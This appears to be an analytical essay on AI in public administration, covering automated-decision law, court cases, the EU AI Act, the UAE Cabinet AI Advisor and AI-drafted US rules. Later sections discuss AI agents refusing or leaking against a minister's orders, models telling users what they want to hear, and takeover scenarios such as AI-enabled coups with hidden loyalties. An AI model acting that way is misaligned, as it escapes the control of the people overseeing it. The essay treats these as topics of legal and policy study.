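Since the Robodebt inquiry, the government has also consulted on a general framework for automated decisions. Under a separate reform of privacy law, federal agencies will have to disclose in their privacy policies, from 10 December 2026, which kinds of significant decisions computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. The cleaner could then find out that her office uses such software, but not how it handled her back pay.

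### Decisions that require judgement

Germany has the clearest rule. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, a public body may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is an authority's freedom to judge whether a broad term, such as "suitable", applies to somebody.

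The cleaner's claim would fail this test because an official may choose to disregard her back pay. A claim from a tenant who earns a steady 1,300 involves no such choice. Lawmakers could therefore allow software to grant the clear cases and leave every possible refusal to an official. The office would save time on most files, and an official would still consider the circumstances of the people with the most to lose.

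The weakness of Germany's Section 35a is that it protects the discretion a statute gives officials without requiring parliament to give them any. Lawmakers can therefore satisfy the rule by removing the discretion, as the Netherlands did for traffic fines. If the housing scheme dropped its exception for unusual payments, software could lawfully refuse the cleaner.

English law has no equivalent section, but judges have long held that officials must not "fetter" their discretion by binding themselves to follow a policy in every case. An office may adopt a policy on back pay if it is willing to listen to someone who asks for an exception. Sales therefore thinks it may be unlawful to automate a discretionary decision without oversight by the person who holds the power. He suggests that such an office might use AI only as an aid, for example to flag cases that need a closer look. He also doubts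 that AI can yet judge whether someone is "of good character" or a "danger to the community".

The rule against fettering restricts software less than it may appear to. Sales points out that the Supreme Court has sometimes recognised a person's right to have an application decided under the government's published policy. If one official follows a policy of disregarding back pay and the next does not, the second may be breaking the law, and software could catch the inconsistency. Software is therefore a good way to apply the policy to ordinary cases, as long as exceptional cases reach somebody who can depart from it.

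### When a recommendation is legally the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions about people that rest on their personal data. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, decisions to which the person has explicitly consented, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with safeguards. Public bodies mostly need the third exception, since someone who applies for benefits does not make a contract with the office and can hardly refuse consent freely.

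The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for an office to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign every letter. Its ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A woman known as OQ had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what it knew about her, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

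The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the question, a bank that received a low score refused the loan in almost all cases. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its score and the bank did not know how it had been calculated. The court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected does not invoke it.

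This reasoning applies when a public body acts on a score that someone else produced. If a national fraud agency scored housing claimants and local offices refused almost everyone with a high score, the agency would be making automated decisions, even though it never sent a refusal letter. The Dutch childcare model looks like an even clearer example, because its high scores stopped payments before an official had found any error.

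How Article 22 applies is less clear when the software and the official belong to the same office. The SCHUFA ruling concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, whereas an official in a housing office can usually open the file. But the court wanted to stop organisations from avoiding Article 22 by presenting the real decision as preparation, and that concern applies equally inside one office. If an official approves 140 recommendations a day without opening the payslips, there is a strong argument that the software is making the decisions.

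How often officials agree with the software overall is relevant but can mislead. As Verfassungsblog (2023) stressed, the SCHUFA result depended on a factual finding about what banks did with low scores. The comparable figure for a housing office is how often officials accept a recommendation to refuse. If software recommends granting 800 claims and refusing 200, that figure is the share of the 200 recommended refusals that officials accept.

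| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended grants that officials accept | 800 of 800 | 800 of 800 |
| Recommended refusals that officials accept | 190 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Overall agreement | 99% | 90% |
| Agreement with refusals | 95% | 50% |

Officials in both offices nearly always follow the software, but only those in office A nearly always refuse when it recommends refusal. Even a 95% rate would not be conclusive, because the recommendations may simply be good. The CJEU set no percentage, so a court would also need to know how the officials reached their decisions.

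Sales suggests that an office should be able to show that the official exercises meaningful rather than token oversight, has the authority and competence to change the result, and considers all the relevant data. Albania's plan for Diella would meet at least part of this test. A procurement expert is to review Diella's recommendations at each of four stages, from drafting contract terms to checking bidders' documents, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025).

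The UK has now put a similar idea into legislation with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what that includes. The Act generally permits such decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It sets stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act makes automation easier under data protection law, but it does not settle Sales's earlier question of whether a particular minister's power extends to software.

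The European Commission's November 2025 proposal would also reword Article 22 to list when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The change would matter less to public bodies, which would still need a law that authorises the decision and protects the person affected.

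In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that such a law must also respect the GDPR's general principles, including accuracy and fairness. The law must require sound statistical methods and steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. It must also give people at least the right to human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision. A parliament could therefore let software decide housing claims, but the cleaner must still be able to tell a person about her back pay.

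### What the person affected must be able to learn

A right to challenge a decision does little for someone who cannot tell what went wrong. In 2025 the CJEU clarified how much an organisation has to explain. The case arose after an Austrian operator refused a customer a phone contract worth €10 a month, following an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it may be appropriate to tell him how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The ruling, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires a concise and intelligible explanation, which most people could not get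 from code.

For the cleaner, a good explanation might be: "We counted 600 in back pay as income. Without it, your average would have been 1,400 and we would have granted your claim." She would then know exactly what to dispute, and could take the explanation to an advice centre and ask for the exception. She still would not know why the office counts back pay, which is a question about the policy.

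A neural network makes this harder, because changing one entry may alter the effect of several others. The office can still rerun her file with different figures if it has kept the version of the model it used. Without that version, it will struggle to show that its explanation describes the procedure it "actually applied".

An organisation can no longer refuse access outright by claiming a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The ruling also bars national laws that exclude access as a general rule when a trade secret is at stake.

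English administrative law is weaker here because it places no general duty on public bodies to give reasons. Sales explains that a statute or fairness in a particular case may require them. Judges also distrust reasons that an official produces only after somebody sues. Sales thinks judges could be somewhat more flexible with automated systems, which may not produce reasons when they make a decision, but should be careful if the responsible official cannot personally explain the result.

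### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

In two American disputes over home care, the Arkansas courts ruled on narrower grounds than the use of an algorithm itself, and the Idaho court examined the quality of the formula. The disputes are nonetheless often cited as proof that courts reject decisions by algorithm.

In January 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm for setting how many hours of care people received under ARChoices, part of Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. That autumn a federal judge, D. Price Marshall, ruled that the state's Department of Human Services had not given adequate notice of the change. The ruling protected more than 7,000 people from arbitrary cuts, according to *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), by Legal Aid of Arkansas, the claimants' lawyers.

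Seven recipients sued in a state court in January 2017. The department's timeline, Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, describes the lawsuit as a challenge to how it had adopted the method. The recipients alleged that the algorithm had cut hours by an average of 43%. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour because they had shown that they were likely to win, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The ruling was not a final judgment on the algorithm or the alleged 43% cut.

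In his final ruling on 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen found that the department had not given the public adequate notice before it adopted the rules, which affected about 8,000 people, Associated Press (2018) reported. He banned the algorithm until the department properly adopted rules for it. The department proposed an emergency rule, and a legislative committee approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

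The state could not simply go back to letting nurses decide. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid had approved ARChoices on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool. During the dispute, an agency official wrote that it would not accept "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The agency was therefore insisting on a formula while a court banned the only one it had approved.

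Griffen's court held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that order in April 2019. Chief Justice Dan Kemp disagreed with the majority and wrote that the department appeared to have "circumvented" the ban, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. None of these rulings held that a state may never use an algorithm to set care hours. Public notice is valuable because it lets people object before a formula takes effect, but a government that failed to give notice can give it later and keep the same formula.

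The Idaho ruling, *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), went further. Idaho used a formula to set the personal budgets that adults with developmental disabilities could spend on help. A federal court held that the formula was too unreliable to be a fair basis for these budgets, so using it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily and violated their constitutional right to due process. American courts assess due process by balancing several interests under *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The court also found fault with the process for challenging budgets.

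Idaho needed a better formula and a workable appeal to fix this problem. Announcing the existing formula more widely would not have been enough. The court did not require nurses or other officials to set every budget, and an accurate, well-tested tool with a proper appeal could meet its objections.

A system that only assists officials can still be unlawful if it exposes people to suspicion that they cannot understand or answer. The Dutch system SyRI profiled people to detect possible social security fraud, but it did not decide anyone's benefit. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled against it because it was not transparent enough and lacked adequate safeguards (Kastanas and Pavlidis, 2025, *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*).

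### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The court rulings mostly came after people had lost money or care. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties that apply before and during use. It classes some systems as high-risk, including those that assess whether people qualify for essential public benefits. For these systems, four articles matter most to a benefits office.

- **Article 14** requires the system's design to allow effective human oversight. The person in charge must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it.
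- **Article 26** applies to the organisation that uses the system. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the results. People must also learn that the system helps to make decisions about them.
- **Article 27** requires a public body to assess the likely effects on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment covers who could suffer harm, how, and what the body will do about it.
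- **Article 86** gives a person a right to an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 fills a gap in the GDPR. A person can use it when an official made the decision with the help of a high-risk system, so she need not first prove that the software effectively made the decision. Kastanas and Pavlidis note that French law already goes in this direction. It requires a public body to explain how far an algorithm contributed to a decision and which data it used, even if an official had the final say.

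The assessment required by Article 27 would have been useful in Arkansas. If the office had been required to describe who might lose care under its new formula, it could have discovered the large cuts before making them. Kastanas and Pavlidis point out that few EU countries require such an assessment in advance. Its value will depend on whether an office is willing to change or abandon a project because of the findings.

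The oversight rules in Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum review time and no share of errors that reviewers must catch, a weakness one would expect from Green's critique of human review. An office can therefore appoint a trained official with full authority to overrule the software and still give him three minutes per file. A regulator could conclude that this is not effective oversight, but the office could plausibly dispute that.

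Kastanas and Pavlidis also find the high-risk category uneven, because a listed system can be exempt from the duties if its actual use poses little risk, while an unlisted system with severe effects is not automatically subject to them. The exception for preparatory work is especially relevant to assistants. A tool that only summarises housing files might be exempt from the high-risk rules, even though the cleaner could lose her benefit if a summary omits the employer's note.

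The high-risk duties don't protect her yet, because the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, migration and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, people rely mainly on the GDPR and national administrative law. Governments that introduce agents in 2026 or 2027 may have well-established systems by the time the duties begin, and those systems will then cost more to change.

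US federal agencies follow guidance that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Under it, AI counts as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. This definition resembles the CJEU's test of whether somebody "draws strongly" on a score, and it also covers systems that only recommend. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, monitor them, train the people who oversee them and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, though senior officials can grant waivers. But the guidance gives individuals no new right to sue, and it applies only to federal agencies, so it would not have bound Arkansas or Idaho.

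### Challenging a system as well as a decision

An individual challenge may correct one refusal and leave thousands of identical ones in place, as tribunal appeals did during Robodebt.

In England, a person who asks a court to review a government decision must act promptly, and normally within three months. That may be too little time to find out that software was involved, obtain its documentation and hire an expert. Sales proposes that judges extend the deadline in suitable cases and that public bodies disclose how a system works before a claim begins. He also suggests that the authority should have to explain the system's results where there are signs of a wider fault, because it holds the information.

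He is more cautious about letting courts strike down a whole system for carrying a risk of unfairness. Under a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, a policy is unlawful if it is clear from the start that it will lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases. Robodebt's averaging would probably fail that test, because it was bound to produce false results for people with uneven incomes. A language model that misreads 2% of files at random might pass, because nobody could say in advance which people it would wrong. Yet such a model could hurt just as many people and be much harder to challenge.

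If a court finds a system unlawful, it has to decide what happens to the earlier cases. In older judgments, courts insisted that officials must obey the law even if chaos follows, but Sales found few cases in which a court had made an order it expected to cause chaos. He suggests orders that do justice to the person who sued and give the authority time to repair an expensive and generally effective system. Suppose the housing office had wrongly counted back pay for 5,000 tenants. A judge could restore the cleaner's benefit at once and give the office six months to reopen the other files. The office could then keep making payments while it corrected the software, but some of the other tenants might lose their homes before it reopened their files.

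## What changes when AI shapes rules, budgets and ministers' choices?

Ministers exercise executive power in the political sense when they decide how much the state will spend on housing benefit, or whether back pay should count as income. Governments have begun to use AI for these choices too, and the safeguards for individual decisions fit them badly. A judge can restore the cleaner's benefit because the cleaner made a claim, was refused and has grounds to complain, whereas a minister's choice about spending or rules involves no case file and no claimant.

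### Why appeals and error rates fit policy poorly

Suppose a housing minister has 12 million a year to spend on housing benefit. She could use it all to raise the income limit, which would give 5,000 new tenants 200 a month each, or to pay the 20,000 poorest existing recipients an extra 50 a month each. Even if an AI adviser could predict the effects of both options perfectly, its predictions would not determine the right choice, because that depends on whether reaching new people matters more than helping the poorest.

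If the adviser recommends one option anyway, its design or instructions have settled that question. Suppose it scores the higher limit 10 for reaching new people and 4 for helping the poorest, and scores the larger payments 0 and 9 on the same criteria. With 60% of the weight on reaching new people and the rest on helping the poorest, the higher limit wins by 7.6 to 3.6. With only 20% on reaching new people, it loses by 7.2 to 5.2. A minister who sees only the ranking cannot tell that a different weight would reverse it. If the adviser is a language model, perhaps nobody chose a weight, and the ranking could change with the wording of the request.

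If the minister chooses the larger payments, an appeal will be little help to a tenant whose income is just above the old limit, because the office will have been correct to refuse them. Courts can strike down a rule that a minister had no power to make or adopted unfairly, but they generally do not consider whether another budget would have been better.

The ministry also cannot find out later which policy was better, because the country adopts only one of them. If homelessness falls the next year, lower rents may be the cause. But the ministry can test some parts of the advice by comparing the forecast cost with the actual cost, or by trying both options in different towns first. It can hold an adviser accountable for its forecasts even where it cannot calculate an error rate for its recommendations.

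For the rest, accountability is political. The minister explains her choice to parliament, the press and voters, and saying "the system ranked it first" does not explain why she preferred it. In the UAE, voters do not choose the government, so accountability depends more on checks within the government.

### The UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor

The UAE Cabinet approved its AI Advisor on 2 September 2026 as part of the wider move to agentic AI. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes 32 specialised AI advisers. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the Cabinet, compare the subject with practice abroad, make recommendations and follow up on decisions around the clock. According to The National, the system connects new topics to relevant past Cabinet decisions.

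Its predecessor is a National Artificial Intelligence System. Middle East AI News reported that, after a trial in Cabinet meetings, this system would become an advisory member of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies from January 2026. Neither system has a vote, unlike the AI on the Kazakh fund's board.

Formally, then, the Advisor is an assistant. WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026) reports that participants in a national AI training programme expected the Advisor to support ministers without replacing their judgement. They spoke nine days after the launch, so they were describing how it was meant to work. One of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, wanted clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability as AI's role grows. Another, Mohammed Alketbi, expected AI to progress from supporting decisions to helping carry them out.

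The AI advisers draw on an approved list of inputs and sources. This keeps out unreliable material, but whoever approves the list also influences which evidence ministers see. If the list omits a study of evictions, the advisers will not cite it to ministers.

A shared adviser could also make ministers' briefings more alike. In many governments, finance and housing officials reach different conclusions about the same proposal, and arguing about it exposes weak assumptions. Thirty-two AI advisers might reproduce some of that disagreement, but probably not much if they all use the same model and sources. The government has not published enough about the design to tell whether they would.

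At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved another system "to issue Cabinet decisions, within a governed framework", with support from agentic AI and the Advisor. The stated aims are continuity and speed. The system might only turn ministers' decisions into formal documents, which is clerical work. Or it might approve routine proposals between meetings unless a minister objects by a deadline, which would give it an executive role at the top of government. The announcement does not specify who must approve a decision before the system issues it.

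### The UAE's system for drafting and revising law

The UAE is also building a system to help write its laws. In April 2025 the Cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to connect all federal and local laws with court rulings, official procedures and public services. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, AI will track the daily effects of laws on people and the economy and regularly suggest changes. The government expects this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The forecast covers evaluation and enactment as well as research and drafting, so some of the time saved could come from shortening debate.

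The Cabinet's General Secretariat published a white paper on the system in January 2026. According to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), the Secretariat worked with the consulting firm PwC and with Presight, part of the Emirati technology group G42. Both firms could gain business if governments adopt such systems.

The UAE's plan includes a "digital twin", a live, machine-readable copy of the country's laws and how they operate. According to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*, AI would find gaps and conflicts, draft new legislation within limits that people set, and measure a law's effects against defined metrics. Policymakers could then issue guidance or make "local adjustments". The white paper puts clear, coherent law ahead of faster law. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at the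 firm, interprets it as keeping an authorised person in command at every critical point.

Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, made the same commitment at Davos, saying that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). The government was still developing the system then, but it had already updated 90% of its federal legislation. Slow drafting had therefore not prevented a very large reform.

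Even if a person approves every draft, whoever chooses the metrics still has power over the rules. Suppose the system monitors the housing scheme's rule on back pay. It may propose abolishing the exception that would have helped the cleaner if it measures spending per claimant, but widening that exception if it measures evictions. Lawyers could review either draft carefully and find no legal fault. The important decision is the earlier choice of what to measure, and the government has not said who will make it.

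### AI in US rulemaking

American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, answer the significant ones and give reasons. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini, a language model, draft its rules. Those rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals.

The department demonstrated the idea to more than 100 employees in December 2025. The presenter took a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of a proposed rule, though one employee recalled that the text of the regulation seemed to be missing. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and staff could do the rest, which one employee took to mean that their job would be to proofread.

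According to notes of a later meeting, the general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule.

At the demonstration, the model determined the content once people had chosen the topic. Drafting can settle policy even when officials think of it as writing. For example, requiring pipeline inspections every five years instead of every three is a safety decision. A specialist might question the number, but a hurried proofreader probably would not.

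A tool that picks rules for repeal influences priorities more obviously. In July 2025, the Washington Post reported on a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) that proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. The software would draft the documents and lawyers would edit them. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) adds that the Treasury has reported a tool that can identify rules for repeal and draft the paperwork. A list of rules to repeal could steer its reviewers from the start, much like DOGE's list of veterans' contracts.

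| System | What it selects or writes | Who reviews the output | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet AI Advisor | A recommendation on each subject | Ministers | How often they reject it |
| System for issuing Cabinet decisions | Unclear | Unclear | Whether ministers must approve every decision |
| UAE lawmaking system | Proposed changes and draft laws | Authorised officials | Which metrics it will use |
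| Gemini at the transport department | Draft rules and their explanations | Department staff, then the White House | How much of the aviation rule it wrote |
| US repeal tools | Rules to abolish, and the documents for doing so | Agency lawyers, under DOGE's plan | Which repeals, if any, began with the software |

The American evidence is mostly about plans. Four senior technology officials told ProPublica that they knew of no plan to use AI for rulemaking at agencies other than the transport department. Two of them doubted the department's claim to be leading the way, and one of the two thought the claim was largely marketing.

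### The argument that officials are a check

The public learned of the transport plan because employees spoke to reporters without authorisation, and of DOGE's proposal because somebody leaked it. Both episodes support an old argument for having many people in government, which rests on four premises:

- leaders need many people to carry out their policies;
- those people have different moral views, so a bad order is likely to reach someone who objects;
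- some of the objectors will protest, leak or refuse, and this can expose or stop the order;
- an AI system doing the same work would not.

An unlawful order is more likely to be exposed if it has to pass through many officials. As a rough calculation, suppose it must pass through 100, and each independently has a 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If AI reduces the number of officials to five, the chance falls to about 10%, and adding 95 copies of one obedient model would not raise it. The 87% figure is too high because real officials watch what their colleagues do, so they don't act independently. But many varied people would still be more likely to expose the order than many copies of one system.

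Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, develop the second and fourth premises. They use "moral agency" to mean the ability to hold responsibility for one's actions. They think a bureaucracy should carry out legislation faithfully and provide stewardship, which means keeping the state stable and capable over the long term. Their account of stewardship draws on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that officials' varied moral outlooks correct and complement one another. This variety allows staff to question instructions and blow the whistle.

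The two purposes can conflict. A ministry that carries out every instruction instantly will also carry out foolish ones. Schmitz and Bryson fear that AI could weaken a bureaucracy's ability to resist even "legitimate" bouts of policy extremism, unless the government keeps enough staff, protects their autonomy and values their differences.

They also explain why software is a poor substitute for an official with a conscience. Developers can make an AI system respond to penalties, but its operators or an attacker can remove that response, whereas nobody can remove an official's fear of prison. They would still allow governments to use AI where people remain clearly accountable, staff can verify that it works, and it harms neither of the bureaucracy's purposes. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how often officials resist or whether AI has made them resist less.

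Losing staff can weaken this check even without AI. ProPublica reported that the transport department had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees after Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. An agency that loses experienced staff has fewer people who would notice a dangerous draft, and more reason to let software write the drafts.

### Gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups

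Two works from 2025 extend the argument from single orders to the state as a whole. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over government without a sudden seizure of power. States have had to respond to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants. If AI does more of that work, a government loses less when people strike, resign or stop cooperating. Similar changes in the economy and culture could reinforce the effect, since companies that depend less on workers might press for laws that suit them.

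A ministry might replace its benefit clerks with AI to cut costs, then its policy analysts to get faster advice. Each step could look sensible at the time, and the public could lose influence over government without anyone intending it. This is a prediction, and it depends on elections, courts and a free press, which also constrain governments, weakening too. Albania's Diella and the UAE's first agents are weak evidence for it so far, because neither has visibly replaced many officials.

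*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that AI could help a small group seize control of a state. Such groups have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI could do their work instead. The systems might be openly loyal to a leader, have a hidden loyalty built into them, or give one group capabilities that nobody else has. Nobody has yet taken over a state in this way. These scenarios matter most for armies, police forces and intelligence services. Using AI to draft transport rules is far from a coup, but a leader who could rule without officials would have less need to persuade them.

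### Officials who comply, and AI that might refuse

The weakest assumption is that officials will act on their objections. Officials kept Australia's unlawful Robodebt scheme running despite warnings from government lawyers, until a Federal Court case stopped them.

Schmitz and Bryson cite the sociologist Max Weber, whose ideal official carries out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". In their account of public service, officials obey in return for secure careers and little blame for acts that follow the rules. Officials under that bargain will probably refuse few orders, which is usually what voters want.

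Refusal can also be harmful. An official who dislikes migrants might ignore a new law entitling them to housing benefit. Some transport staff may oppose deregulation, but an elected government has the right to repeal rules lawfully. The case for resistance is therefore strongest when an order breaks the law, and much weaker when staff merely disagree with it.

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the person in charge orders them. Otherwise an agent could become what they call an AI henchman, loyal to its user and indifferent to the law. They think the law could place duties on AI agents without recognising them as people with rights.

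If this worked, it would reverse the earlier calculation, because 100 copies of a law-following model might all refuse an unlawful order where 100 frightened officials might all comply. But the model would have to be right about the law. In Robodebt, an agent might have found the 2014 legal advice and refused to average incomes. The department could then have shown it the later opinion that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". The agent would have had to either defer to the department's lawyers and average incomes, or overrule them and take on some of a court's work.

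Current models offer only a little evidence about whether an AI agent would disobey a minister. Ascher writes that language models generally do as they are told and tend to tell users what they want to hear. He also found that one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, generally declined to make plainly wrong legal arguments after he had instructed it to be candid. This is one lawyer's informal experience with drafting, not a direct test.

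The harder problem is who controls whether the agent refuses. If a minister's own staff can change the model's instructions, they can make sure it won't refuse before they give the order. A legislature could require an independent body to approve such changes and keep a record of them. An agent that refuses to act leaves the decision with people, but one that leaks files to a newspaper could expose thousands of claimants because it misread a document. It would be safer for an office to have the agent report its refusals to an auditor or a parliamentary committee.

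### What administrative law suggests about delegation

Legislatures have long delegated power to agencies that know more than they do and may have different aims. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) examines how American law handles such delegation. He asks whether AI should help govern AI, but the rules he discusses were written for ordinary public agencies, so they apply quite naturally to ministries that use AI.

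**Narrow purposes.** The US Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be explicit when it delegates major questions. An instruction to "improve housing policy" would leave an AI system to decide what counts as an improvement. Ministers would leave much less to the system, and get options they could compare, if they asked it to "find three ways to cut evictions within the present budget, and list who would lose from each".

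Courts require an agency to give its true reasons, not a plausible justification that it produces afterwards. This makes the transport department's plan legally risky. One employee recalled the presenter calling most of the text in the preambles to its rules "word salad", but agencies use preambles to explain their reasons. If officials relax an inspection rule to save companies money and then ask Gemini for a safety argument, the published reason will not be the real one. Ascher recommends that reviewers see the prompts, which would reveal this.

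Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn rules in future cases because of AI's part in them, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concern that AI could make future agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

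Caputo is more hopeful and thinks that techniques for inspecting models could eventually give people better insight into an AI system's reasons than they have into an official's, though this depends on unfinished research. Ascher's advice is easier to apply now. He would let an agency use AI only as fast as its staff can check the results, and not at all where checking takes as much work as doing the task. For instance, a lawyer can check that a draft fits one court ruling but would struggle to check that it fits all of them.

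**Public participation.** People who will live under a rule often know things its drafters do not. Agencies now use AI to sort comments, which can help when thousands arrive but could also cause staff to miss an important one. Suppose 9,999 letters repeat a campaign's text and one pipeline engineer reports that a certain valve fails after four years. The summary "most respondents favour stricter inspection" would be accurate but would omit the most useful fact. Ascher suggests testing such tools on old consultations, where staff have already identified the significant comments.

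**Powers that stay with people.** Caputo suggests reserving some decisions, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, for humans or for AI under close human direction. By the same reasoning, a legislature could let AI forecast the effects of a new crime, a budget cut or the loss of an entitlement, but require elected politicians to decide. It would also need to reserve the choice of metrics and approved sources for people, because a minister who leaves those to the system has delegated much of the policy before she reads any recommendation.

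## Must a government give up accountability to gain efficiency?

A government does not necessarily have to choose between speed and accountability. Independent checks on a model, published prompts and powers reserved for ministers all take time that an office could spend on closing cases, but they can also prevent mistakes that cost money. An office that considers only the time its safeguards take will probably adopt too few of them.

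### How the US Supreme Court weighed a hearing against its cost

American courts weigh these costs with a test from 1976, which also governed the Idaho dispute over care budgets. The test comes from the case of Eldridge, who had received disability benefits since 1968. In March 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire about his health. After obtaining reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, the agency wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended, gave its reasons and invited more evidence. Eldridge disputed one point in writing, but his benefits stopped after July. Although he could have had a hearing later, he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before the payments stopped.

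Writing for the majority, Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, told courts to weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure takes it away wrongly, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the money and work the safeguard would require.

In 1970 the court had required a hearing before a state ended welfare payments. Powell thought Eldridge had a weaker case for a hearing, and the court ruled against him. Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, so a person who lost them was more likely to have other income. The decisions rested mainly on medical reports, and a hearing is less useful for checking those than for judging someone's honesty. Claimants could also see the evidence and answer it before the payments stopped, and they received full back pay if they won.

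Justice William Brennan dissented over the size of the harm. According to the oral argument, the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the whole family was sleeping in one bed. Powell himself acknowledged that a final decision took more than a year, and back pay after that long doesn't return a foreclosed home.

The two sides could not agree on the error rate either. Their figures ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on whether reversals were counted as a share of all decisions or only of those appealed. If 56 of 1,000 people appeal and 33 of them win, the agency is reversed in 59% of appeals but only 3.3% of all its decisions. Neither figure includes wrong decisions that nobody appealed. Powell gave such statistics limited weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the agency had misjudged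 the original file.

He also wrote that financial cost alone is "not a controlling weight". Under the test, a court must consider cost, but an agency cannot win simply by showing that a safeguard is expensive.

### The same weighing as a sum

Powell put no numbers on his factors, but an office can turn them into a rough formula:

cost per case = processing cost + chance of error × harm per error

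Suppose a claim costs the housing office 60 when staff decide it, and they get 6% of claims wrong. Software costs 5 per claim and gets 8% wrong. The software saves 55 per claim but makes two more mistakes per hundred claims. It is cheaper overall if the average error does less than 2,750 of harm, because 0.02 × 2,750 = 55.

Now suppose the software proposes to refuse one claim in ten, and an official spends 60 reviewing each proposed refusal. The reviews add 6 to the average cost of a claim and cut errors to 7%. The saving over staff falls to 49, but the gap in error rates falls to one percentage point, so the limit rises to 4,900.

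| Average harm per error | 300 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 78 | 180 | 420 |
| Software alone | 29 | 165 | 485 |
| Software, with human review of refusals | 32 | 151 | 431 |

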